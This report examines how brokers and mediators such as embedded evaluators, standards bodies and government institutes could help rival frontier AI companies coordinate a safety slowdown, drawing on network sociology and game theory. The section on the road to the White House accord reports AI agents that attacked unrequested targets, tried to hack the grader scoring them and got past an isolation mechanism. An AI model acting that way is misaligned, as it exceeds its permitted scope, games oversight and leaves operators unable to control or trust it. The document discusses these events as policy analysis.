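# Brokers and intermediaries in coordination between rival AI developers

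## Who stands between rival AI companies, and why does it matter now?

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. They compete with each other, and with Meta and xAI, for customers, researchers and investors, and each wants to release the strongest model first. They also share a risk, because if one of them loses control of a model, or sells one that helps somebody build a biological weapon, the harm will extend beyond that company's customers. Some safety measures therefore do much good only if the rivals adopt them together.

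An intermediary is any person or body that stands between rivals and passes, checks, holds or arranges something for them. Intermediaries include industry associations, outside testers, government institutes, an investor with money in two competitors, and an engineer who leaves one company for another. Some help rivals reach agreements they could not reach alone. Others leak secrets, come to serve whoever pays them, or give a cartel a place to meet. The subject became pressing for AI in September 2026, when the heads of several competing companies said within days of each other that development should slow down.

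### Why companies that want to slow down may not

Suppose two rival AI companies have each finished a new model and must decide whether to spend three more months testing it. Executives at both companies would most like both to wait, since each company would lose a little revenue but neither would fall behind. They would least like to wait alone, because their company would bear the expense of the delay and lose customers to its rival, while the public would be hardly any safer with the rival's less tested model on sale. If both skip the tests, they keep their relative positions but run more risk. Each company will therefore wait if it is fairly sure the other is waiting, and release its model if it is unsure. When both are unsure, both release, even though both would have preferred to wait.

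Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company would cooperate if it believed the other would. Someone both companies trust could solve the problem by calling each one to confirm that the other is willing.

In a harsher version, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each executive would most like to ship while the other waits. The same two phone calls now make things worse, since news that the rival is waiting is a good reason to ship. A go-between can still catch whoever breaks a promise, but somebody must then punish the breach through a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of future cooperation. It is hard to tell from outside which version the AI companies are in, and the answer may differ from one company to the next. Public statements are weak evidence, because an executive who secretly hoped to ship while others waited would also call on everybody to slow down.

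AI companies have good reason to fear waiting alone. ABC News gave several reasons in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026): competition has driven part of the recent progress, the White House does not want to lose its lead over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for very large stock-market listings, though OpenAI postponed its own. Being careful also takes money and time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that monitoring and safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use) "have significant costs", as ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He added that pacing would be well worth it.

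Rivals also find it hard to check each other's promises to slow down. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but hardly anyone outside a company can tell how fast it is training the next one, what its internal tests found, or whether its managers acted on the results.

Competition law also restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, and a safety motive does not automatically excuse them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman, by contrast, saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They may have had different measures in mind, since Amodei was writing about limits on the speed of progress and Altman about safety work in general.

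### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House

Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by early August 2026, OpenAI was describing how its own AI agents had coordinated in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

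Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September (Cheng 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*), just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology. A few days before the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would work with other frontier companies with or without government support.

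Amodei had changed his mind about speed for two reasons. The first was that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and since roughly the summer this had made progress much faster. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater ability could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Companies would continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

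He proposed three steps and added that companies and governments need not take them strictly in order.

The first is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei gave the example of METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.

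The second step is coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third is global coordination that includes authoritarian governments as far as possible. According to Amodei, the easiest global agreement would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He likened the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

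The first step moved fastest because it is the only one a company can take alone. The other steps depend on it, since nobody can enforce a speed limit without a way to measure speed. Amodei has a stake in the matter because he runs one of the competitors, and he acknowledged in the essay that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit. But a company that invites outsiders to watch its training runs takes on a real burden, and that counts for more than calling on others to slow down.

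Endorsements came quickly. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, agreed that development needed to slow, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed a different kind of intermediary, a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. By mid-September leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Those talks began before that month's alarm.

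On 29 September President Donald Trump brought the companies to the White House for lunch, where six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Others, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, came to the lunch but did not sign, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

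The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company pledges four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
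2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets faults fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and they accepted that lawmakers might one day turn the pledges into law.

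Companies face no penalty for breaking these commitments, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people oversee it, but nobody explained who would sit on it or what force its decisions would have. Several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, as Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, and they had not always worked. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past a mechanism that OpenAI built to isolate it from the web. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the breach. That report casts doubt on the accord's first two layers, which depend on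 managers listening to their own staff.

The accord is weakest on the problem that made a coordinated slowdown attractive. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had wanted all along. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the four layers give them no way to do so. Each company finds its own auditor, who reports to that company's own board, so rivals can't learn from the audits whether it is safe to wait.

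Amodei and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, differed on how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Governments then addressed the international side in general terms, agreeing in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published on 10 November, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

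### Four jobs, and who does them

Intermediaries do four different jobs, and people often mix them up.

Carrying information means taking a message, a warning or a set of data from one party to another, and the carrier need not know whether it is true. Vouching means putting one's reputation behind a person or a claim, as a former colleague does when she tells a worried executive that his counterpart keeps her word. Verifying takes more work, because the intermediary has to examine evidence, such as test results or records of a training run, and report what it found. Convening means bringing the parties together and setting the rules of the conversation, which a good convener may be able to do without knowing anything about the parties' models.

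| Intermediary | Example | What it passes, checks or holds | Main jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortia (bodies that competitors set up and fund together) | Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 | Passes safety methods and warnings among members | Carrying, convening |
| Outside evaluators | METR | Check models, training and promises; hold what they saw inside each company | Verifying, vouching |
| Government testing institutes | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Check models for dangerous abilities; hold the results | Verifying |
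| Standards bodies | The body that Hassabis proposed | Hold common tests and definitions; may check models against them | Verifying, convening |
| Shared investors and suppliers | Nvidia | Hold knowledge of several rivals' orders, finances and plans | Carrying |
| Unofficial conveners | Universities and think tanks that host private meetings | Arrange talks; pass on views that nobody will state officially | Convening, carrying |
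| Employees who move or talk | The founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI | Pass know-how, opinions and personal trust, and sometimes secrets | Carrying, vouching |

The categories overlap. Nvidia signed the accord beside companies that buy its chips, so it is both a party to the pledge and a supplier that can see much of what the other parties are planning. The US government does several of the jobs itself. An order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which officials and companies find and fix software flaws, and it called for a classified test of models' hacking abilities (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In August officials convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to discuss the rules for frontier models. As hosts, the officials could decide who saw the resulting rulebook. They kept it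 private, and smaller AI companies complained.

Each obstacle to a joint slowdown calls for a different kind of help from intermediaries. A company that fears being the only one to wait is less afraid when someone credible vouches for or verifies that the others are waiting too. Companies that can't see what their rivals are doing need a verifier, because executives can meet every month and still not know what is running in each other's data centres. The legal difficulty depends on what passes between the companies and who arranges it, so it most affects intermediaries who carry information or convene meetings.

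Problems arise when one person has to do two of the jobs at once. Suppose the same organisation places evaluators in two rival companies. To help the slowdown, it must be able to tell the first company that the second is keeping its promise. To check this, its staff must see training plans and test results that the second company would never show a competitor. They may pass on the verdict, but any explanation of how they reached it risks leaking the second company's confidential information to the first.

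## What does a broker gain, and when do the parties gain too?

An evaluator with staff inside two rival companies knows things about each that would be valuable to the other. Network sociologists call this kind of intermediary a broker, meaning one with ties to two or more parties that have weak or no ties to each other. They have mostly studied how the position affects the broker, and have much less evidence on whether it leaves the parties better off.

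### Simmel's third party

In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), the sociologist Georg Simmel asked what changes when a third person joins two others. He thought the newcomer could mediate between the pair, profit from their separation, or set them against each other.

A mediator mainly calms a quarrel by restating each side's angry demands coolly, so that they don't provoke even angrier replies. The parties also argue more carefully, because each needs good reasons to win the mediator over. But Simmel thought this worked only when both sides already believed that their circumstances favoured peace. A mediator could help two AI companies whose executives would both rather wait than race, but a calm restatement won't change their minds if each would rather ship while the other waits. An arbitrator can do more, because the parties agree beforehand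 to accept the ruling, though they will only do that if both trust the arbitrator to be fair.

People can be impartial because they have no stake in either side or because they have an equal stake in both. Simmel thought the outsider had the easier job, and noted that medieval Italian cities often took their judges from other cities. Someone with equal stakes has trouble proving that the stakes are equal, and both sides tend to be suspicious. An investor with money in two rival AI companies would face that difficulty.

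Simmel called the profiteer the *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices". A small party in parliament can extract large concessions if its few votes decide which of two big parties wins. Shoppers are in the same position when sellers compete for them, and they would lose it if the sellers formed a coalition. So when the rivals who want to cooperate are companies with customers, the third party's loss may also be the public's.

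A third party who divides and rules creates the quarrel itself. According to Simmel, the Incas split each newly conquered people into two halves and gave the two chiefs slightly different ranks. Chiefs of equal rank might have worked together, and a chief of much lower rank might have obeyed the other, but a small difference kept both jealous. A chip supplier could do something similar by hinting to each of two AI companies that the other was about to place an enormous order.

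In all these cases the third party's advantage disappears once the other two unite. Simmel's example was the English crown after 1066, which gained power because its Norman and Anglo-Saxon subjects had no common law to hold against it, and lost that power as the two peoples merged. He also described a way to weaken the third party even when the other two stay divided. English trades fought over who had the right to do a given job, and employers used the quarrel to push wages down. The proposed solution was a standard wage for each kind of work, whoever did it, so that employers could still choose between the trades but could no longer use their rivalry to lower wages. A published safety standard could similarly weaken a broker between AI companies. If both companies can read the same test, the broker has less room to tell each one something different about what its rival considers safe.

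Even an honest mediator gets in the way a little. Simmel wrote that mediation "separates in the very act of uniting", and the parties find it a nuisance once they no longer need it.

### From bridges to structural holes

Seventy years later the American sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why ties between groups are often weak. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) he argued that if Ann is close to both Ben and Carl, Ben and Carl will probably get to know each other. Strong ties therefore tend to sit inside clusters of people who all know each other. A bridge, a tie that is the only route between two clusters, is usually weak. Granovetter interviewed people who had recently changed jobs, and 54 of them had heard of the new job through a personal contact. Only about 17% of those 54 saw that contact often. The rest saw theirs occasionally or rarely, and these contacts moved in different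 circles and so had different news.

Ronald Burt, another American sociologist, focused on the gap rather than the bridge across it. In *Structural Holes*, Burt (1992) called the gap between two parties that lack a direct tie a structural hole, and argued that these holes create opportunities for whoever can span them. The people on either side may know that the others exist. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt (2000) explained that a hole only means they are busy with their own work and don't follow what the others are doing. That describes the AI companies quite well. Their chief executives know each other, and several have worked together, but they can't see into each other's training runs.

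According to Burt, a broker across such a hole gains information and control. The broker hears news early, from several sources, and decides what to pass on. Burt wrote that brokers move "accurate, ambiguous, or distorted information" between their contacts to get better terms. The same position has helped people in organised crime and fraud.

The parties can gain too. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) lists four ways a broker can create value. The simplest is to tell each group about the other's interests and difficulties. A broker might also carry a good practice from one group to another, see that the methods of a seemingly unrelated group apply to another group's work, or combine ideas from both. The first two look most useful for AI companies. An executive who thinks a rival is refusing to delay a release out of greed may negotiate differently after learning that the rival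 has promised a large customer a release date. And a method that one company develops for catching models that hack their tests is useful to other companies.

### What an introduction costs the broker

Burt's index of network constraint puts a number on how little room a person's contacts leave them. A low score means many contacts who don't know each other, and so many holes to span. The formula is:

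c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here c_i is the constraint on the broker, i, and p_ij is the share of the broker's time and energy that goes to contact j. For any other contact q, p_iq is the share of the broker's time that goes to q, and p_qj is the share of q's time that goes to j. Their product is the broker's indirect investment in j through q. The formula adds the direct and indirect shares for each contact, squares each total, and sums the squares.

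Suppose a broker divides her time equally among her contacts, and the companies do the same. If she deals with two companies that have no tie to each other, each gets half her time and no indirect ties add to her constraint, which is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With three such companies, her constraint is 3 × (1/3)², or about 0.33.

Suppose she then introduces the two companies to each other, and each gives half its time to her and half to its rival. Her investment in company A is 0.5 directly plus 0.5 × 0.5 indirectly through company B, or 0.75. Squaring this gives 0.5625, and adding the same amount for company B brings her constraint to 1.125.

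| The broker's contacts | Constraint if they have no ties to each other | Constraint if they all have ties to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Three companies | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Six companies | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The introduction more than doubles her constraint. If she had collected six clients and then introduced them all to each other, she would be slightly more constrained than a broker between two companies that never talk. Her clients can now ask each other directly, so she loses her head start on news. She also can't tell them different stories, because they will compare notes. A broker who lives off her position may therefore lose by making the introductions her clients need, which is one reason brokerage is unstable.

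But the index only measures one person's room for manoeuvre, not their welfare. Before the introduction, each company was in contact only with the broker, which gives it a constraint of 1. Afterwards all three are tied to each other and each scores 1.125. Everyone's constraint has risen, but a direct line plainly doesn't hurt two rivals who want it so they can reassure each other.

### Managers with good ideas

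In a 2004 study, Burt tested whether brokers do better at work by surveying the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of one of America's largest electronics companies. He asked whom they discussed their work with and what one thing they would change to improve the supply chain, and 455 answered. Two senior executives then scored the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing whose they were.

Managers with the lowest constraint averaged 2.4 for their ideas, against 1.5 for those with the highest. Both executives dismissed 14% of the ideas from the low-constraint group and 43% from the high-constraint group. Brokers also had better careers. Holding age constant, Burt estimated that a manager with very low constraint (10 on a scale that runs to 100) had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28% for a manager with the maximum. Senior managers and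 executives with lower constraint also tended to be paid more.

These are correlations from one company, and Burt said that networks don't cause anything by themselves. Managers who are good at their jobs may attract more contacts. Johnson and Sasson (2026), in *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, raised a deeper problem with the measure. Burt's original formula weights each contact by how hard that contact would be to replace, but researchers nearly always set the weight to 1. Johnson and Sasson split this simplified formula into a part that depends only on the number and evenness of a person's ties and a part that depends on whether the contacts know each other. They simulated more than 80,000 plausible networks and reran two published studies. Nearly all the variation in constraint came from the number and evenness of ties, and hardly any from structural holes.

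So research that relies on the index, including Burt's, may show only that people with more contacts do better. In the electronics company he studied, the more colleagues named a manager as someone they talked to, the lower that manager's constraint tended to be (a correlation of −0.77). Johnson and Sasson take no position on whether the theory of structural holes is right. The arithmetic of the introduction still holds, because in a network of two or three companies a new tie between them changes the score a great deal. But this arithmetic is weaker evidence than it looks that a real broker's career would suffer.

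The electronics company gained much less from brokerage than its brokers did. Ten months after the survey, Burt gave the head of the supply chain a list of 100 top ideas and asked whether the managers who proposed them had tried to win support for them. Only 16 had. Most managers had discussed their idea with close colleagues who already talked to each other, so few ideas reached other divisions. Burt concluded that the potential value to the company "was dissipated in the distribution of ideas". Similarly, an AI safety researcher with friends at three companies might build an excellent reputation while the companies coordinated no more than before.

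### Brokers who introduce people

David Obstfeld (2005), in *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation*, described a broker who closes the gap between people, the *tertius iungens* or "third who joins". This broker introduces people who don't know each other, or helps people who already know each other work together on something new. Obstfeld studied the engineering division of a carmaker through observation and a survey. Among other things, the survey measured how inclined employees were to do this, using statements about introducing colleagues who might have a common interest.

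People with more of this habit were more involved in innovation, and so were people with dense networks, whose contacts already knew each other. A simple reading of Burt would not predict the second result. It probably arises because having an idea and carrying it out are different tasks. Someone who works across two departments may be the first to see that a part from one would solve a problem in the other, but getting the part into a car requires designers, buyers and production engineers to cooperate, and they cooperate more easily if they know each other.

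Obstfeld's result comes closer than Burt's to showing that the parties gain, since people make an innovation together. But he measured whether individuals took part in innovation, not whether the colleagues they introduced were glad of it. Much of the field has a similar slant. For *Network Brokerage*, a review of research on brokers, Kwon et al. (2020) searched only 58 journals in management and related fields, plus *Social Networks*. Researchers who publish there usually want to know who gets promoted or which firm performs better. These are reasonable things to study, but two hostile companies deciding whether to trust a go-between need to know whether they would gain from it.

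### Whose side is the broker on?

Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez (1989) sorted brokers by the groups they belong to. In their scheme, which textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Brokerage* still teach, something passes from a source through a broker to a recipient. The list below gives the five types of broker, each with an invented example from the AI industry that counts each company as a group.

| Role | Who belongs to the same group | Example |
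|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Source, broker and recipient | An Anthropic manager takes a worry from the company's safety researchers to its product team |
| Gatekeeper | Broker and recipient | An OpenAI security lead decides which outside warnings reach the company's engineers |
| Representative | Source and broker | A Google DeepMind policy officer tells a rival what DeepMind's researchers would accept |
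| Consultant | Source and recipient, but not the broker | A METR evaluator tells a company's board what its engineers are doing |
| Liaison | Nobody | A US government institute passes a warning from Anthropic to Meta |

A person can hold several roles at once. The OpenAI security lead is a gatekeeper when warnings come in and a representative when OpenAI's warnings go out. The roles also depend on how we group the parties. If all the frontier AI companies count as one group, the government institute in the last row becomes a consultant, because it is an outsider carrying a message between two members.

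The roles suit different work. The William T. Grant Foundation, an American funder of research on young people, pointed out that gatekeepers are well placed to filter information because they share a setting and a language with the people who will use it. Liaisons may find it easier to combine knowledge from both sides. This suggests that a warning about a dangerous model might need two brokers, an outsider whom both companies trust to pass it on and an insider who can persuade the engineers to take it seriously.

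Fernandez and Gould then tested whether these positions bring influence. In *A Dilemma of State Power* (1994), they took data on which organisations in American health policy talked to each other, counted how often each one played each of the five roles, and compared this with how influential the others considered it. Brokers tended to have more influence. But government bodies that linked outside organisations, as consultants or liaisons, had more influence only if they took no public side on the policies at stake.

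This finding matters for the AI industry because the US government wants to act as a broker while holding its own policy views. Officials who convene rival companies while publicly backing one company's position on pacing risk losing the others' confidence. An evaluator who campaigns for a particular law may have the same trouble, although Fernandez and Gould found the effect only for government. Their study measured influence in the eyes of other organisations, so it doesn't show that neutral brokers produced better health policy. A broker can be neutral and influential without helping the parties. Still, companies are unlikely to share sensitive information with a broker they no longer listen to.

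### The case for closed networks

The sociologist James Coleman thought people gain most from closure, meaning a network in which everybody knows everybody else. Burt's 2000 review quotes his 1988 and 1990 work on this at length. Coleman's examples included the wholesale diamond trade and rotating-credit associations, whose members all pay into a pot that each takes home in turn. A member who receives the pot early could disappear with it. Members can take that risk because they know and trust one another, and because anyone who ran off would have to face all of them afterwards. Coleman argued that reputations can't form in an open network, where people who have dealt with the same cheat never meet.

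In AI, this is a good argument against relying on a lone broker. Suppose three companies promise through one evaluator to test their models for an extra three months, and otherwise have no contact. If one breaks its promise, only the evaluator knows, and she may have signed an agreement not to tell. If the companies' safety teams also talk to each other and share outside contacts, more people could notice and object. A company that cheats then risks its reputation with all of them at once, which makes each promise easier to believe. Similarly, Granovetter wrote that he would feel bad about cheating an old friend even if nobody found out, and much worse if their mutual friends discovered it and told each other.

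Coleman's argument is about the welfare of the parties, because the members of the credit association get loans they couldn't otherwise get. It does more to explain how a group keeps its promises than how rivals who don't trust each other come to make any. Burt found that closure is associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust, since people in a tight circle pass on grievances as readily as praise. If two AI companies are already feuding, introducing their staff to each other could spread the feud.

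Burt eventually concluded that people need both, writing in 2000 that holes are the source of value but closure can be essential to realizing it. The dense networks of Obstfeld's engineers support the case for closure. Holes also seem to have helped the 16 managers who pursued their ideas, since they tended to have contacts in other groups and had discussed their ideas with people beyond their closest colleagues.

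David Krackhardt, who studies networks in organisations, drew on Simmel in his work on closure. He called a strong, mutual tie between two people "Simmelian" if both also have strong, mutual ties to the same third person. When he reanalysed old data on students who shared a house, he found that these ties lasted longer than others. The third person can calm a quarrel between the other two, or side with one of them against unreasonable behaviour by the other.

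Krackhardt's *The Ties That Torture* (1999) argues that a broker who belongs to two tight groups may have less freedom than someone who belongs to only one, because she has to follow the rules of both in front of people who will notice if she doesn't. Burt's broker is free because she sits between groups whose members can't compare notes. An evaluator who spends a year working inside each of two AI companies could easily end up in Krackhardt's position, with colleagues at the first who expect her to protect its secrets and colleagues at the second who expect to hear whether the first is keeping its word.

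## How can a go-between help rivals that distrust each other to agree?

An evaluator who works inside two rival AI companies may know that one of them is keeping its promise, but the other still has to decide whether to believe her. Game theorists study this problem as mediation. A mediator can talk to both sides, even privately, but she can't punish anyone or change what each side stands to gain. She can help only by changing what the parties expect of each other.

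### When a reassurance is worth having

The assurance game from the start of this report looks like this with numbers attached. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 4 each | Company 0, rival 3 |
| **Company races** | Company 3, rival 0 | 2 each |

Let p be the probability that the rival will slow down. Slowing earns the company 4p on average, and racing earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so when p is at least 2/3. A company that puts the chance at 1/2 will race, because racing earns an average of 2.5 and slowing earns 2.

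The company has reason to doubt its rival if some companies have different payoffs. Suppose half of all companies would earn 5 by racing alone, and so would race whatever anyone else did. A mediator examines the rival and reports whether it is willing to slow down, and her reports are right with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the company's belief that the rival is willing, after a report saying so, is ½q / (½q + ½(1 − q)), which equals q. If she is right 80% of the time, the company's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and slowing now earns 3.2 against 2.8 for racing. If she is right only 60% of the time, the company will still race. If she reassures everybody whatever she finds, the belief stays at 0.5, because the company would have heard the same thing about an unwilling rival.

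A mediator has to reassure both companies. Even a company that is willing to hold back will race if it has been given no reason to trust its rival, so the mediator has to vouch for each company to the other, and each needs to know that she has done so. Both may still keep racing, because if each expects the other to ignore the mediator, each does best to ignore her too.

### Why a mediator who only wants a deal fails

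Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, found that whether a mediator wants to report honestly what she found depends on how she feels about one side cooperating while the other takes advantage. If she deals with the parties only once, she will be honest with both only if she would rather see no deal than see either side exploit the other.

Suppose a mediator values a joint slowdown at 10 and any other outcome at 0, even one in which company B takes advantage of company A by racing while A slows down. She knows that A is willing to slow down, but her evidence, which is right 80% of the time, indicates that B is not. If she warns A, both companies race and she gets 0. If she vouches for B and A believes her, A slows down, and there is a 20% chance that B does too. Lying is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, so she lies. A can work this out, and will ignore her even when she is telling the truth.

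Now suppose the broker values a one-sided slowdown at −5. Vouching for B when her evidence is bad is then worth 2 − 4 = −2 to her, so she warns A instead. When her evidence is good, vouching is worth 8 − 1 = 7, so she vouches. A can believe her in both cases.

This makes it harder for people who campaign for a slowdown to act as go-betweens. Someone who thinks any delay at any company makes the world safer would be glad to see one company slow down alone, so that company has little reason to believe her when she says its rival will follow. An evaluator who thinks a lone slowdown only gives the lead to the less careful company would be more convincing.

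If a mediator favors company A over company B, A can trust what she says about B, since she doesn't want B to take advantage of A. But B can't trust what she says about A. An investor with a larger stake in A than in B would be in this position.

Concern for her reputation can sometimes keep a mediator honest when her preferences alone would not. In a repeated version of Kydd's model, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheated. A somewhat biased mediator may stay honest to protect her future work, though a strongly biased one won't. Kydd's examples were the judges at medieval Champagne fairs, who kept records of merchants' misconduct and had long careers to protect, and President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who would have gained enormously from a settlement and was unlikely to mediate anything as important again. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues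 argued in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have more to lose by deceiving people, because their press is more likely to expose them. METR, which presumably hopes to test AI models for years, is more like the judges than the president. But concern for its reputation might also make it too cautious, since mediators in Kydd's model never lose work for warning parties against a rival who would have kept its word.

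Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a mediator must be biased to be believed. But Kydd's model deals with a different kind of doubt, where one side in a negotiation doesn't know whether the other would rather fight than accept a poor offer. A mediator who only wants peace will always say that the other side is ready to fight, because this pushes the listener to offer more. The listener will therefore believe the warning only from a mediator biased enough in their favor to tell them when they could offer less.

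In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's military ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and the Argentines didn't believe him. In 1999 Russia, which was close to Serbia, warned Slobodan Milosevic that NATO was preparing a ground invasion over Kosovo, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledged that another scholar disagreed about Kosovo, arguing that Russia no longer sided with Serbia and that the threatened invasion was not important.

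A mediator who wants a deal too much will play down the risk that the other side cheats and exaggerate the risk that it walks out. AI companies negotiating a slowdown would worry about both. An impartial evaluator is better placed to say whether a rival will keep its promise. But an executive who wants to know whether that rival would walk out if he asked for another month's delay might do better to ask one of his own board members who knows the rival well. Such board members are hard to find, because those closest to one side often know least about the other.

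### Telling each side only its own part

A mediator can also help when rivals don't doubt each other's motives. Suppose two companies each have a risky model ready, and releasing both at once would be a disaster.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 6 each | Company 2, rival 7 |
| **Company releases** | Company 7, rival 2 | 0 each |

Game theorists call this game chicken. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used these payoffs to show the effect private information can have. Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria, meaning combinations of choices that neither company would want to change on its own. In two of them, one company releases its model and the other holds back. In the third, each company chooses at random and holds back with probability 2/3. Each then averages 14/3 (about 4.67),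 but both release one time in nine.

Suppose a mediator draws one of three cards at random. One card has both companies hold back, and each of the other two has a different company release while its rival holds back. She tells each company only its own instruction. A company told to release knows its rival is holding back, so it earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by disobeying. A company told to hold back knows its rival is equally likely to hold back or release. It earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. Both companies therefore obey, they never release together, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

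Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, and it depends on the mediator keeping the card secret. If both companies saw the card, then whenever both were told to hold back, each would be tempted to release and earn 7. The mediator could instead toss a coin in public to decide which company releases, but each company would then average only 4.5.

The economist Roger Myerson extended the idea to parties with secrets. His mediator collects a confidential report from each side and then gives each a private recommendation, designed so that neither gains by lying or disobeying. Forges and Ray (2024) reviewed fifty years of this work in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* and found that the vast majority of people in recent laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell why.

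A mediator who only makes recommendations can't get players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because, as Aumann pointed out, each player does better by defecting whatever the mediator suggests. To help, the mediator would need the players to bind themselves in some way. Forges and Ray describe a different game in which the players can't get payoffs above 3 each, even with private recommendations, but average 4 if both promise beforehand to follow the mediator's draw. Rival companies could try something similar by giving a go-between sealed promises that take effect only if the others promise the same.

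### When direct talks would do as well

Companies that can talk to each other directly may not need a mediator. Fey and Ramsay (2010) proved in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that in one large class of disputes, a mediator who knows only what the parties tell her adds nothing to direct talks.

Their simplest example has two countries disputing a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost the first country 0.1 and the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Only the second country knows its own cost. The first country makes one demand, which the second can accept or reject by going to war. If the first demands 0.6, the second will accept whatever its cost. If the first demands the whole territory, the second will accept if its cost is high and fight if it is low. The larger demand earns the first country ½ × 1 + ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) =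 0.7 on average, so it makes that demand, and there is a 50% chance of war.

The second country wants to say that war would do it little harm, because the first country would make it a better offer if it believed this. But the second country would say so whether or not it was true, so the first country ignores the claim. A mediator doesn't solve this problem. If the first country believes her, the second has the same reason to lie to her. If the first country doesn't believe her, the second can safely tell her the truth, but doing so achieves nothing.

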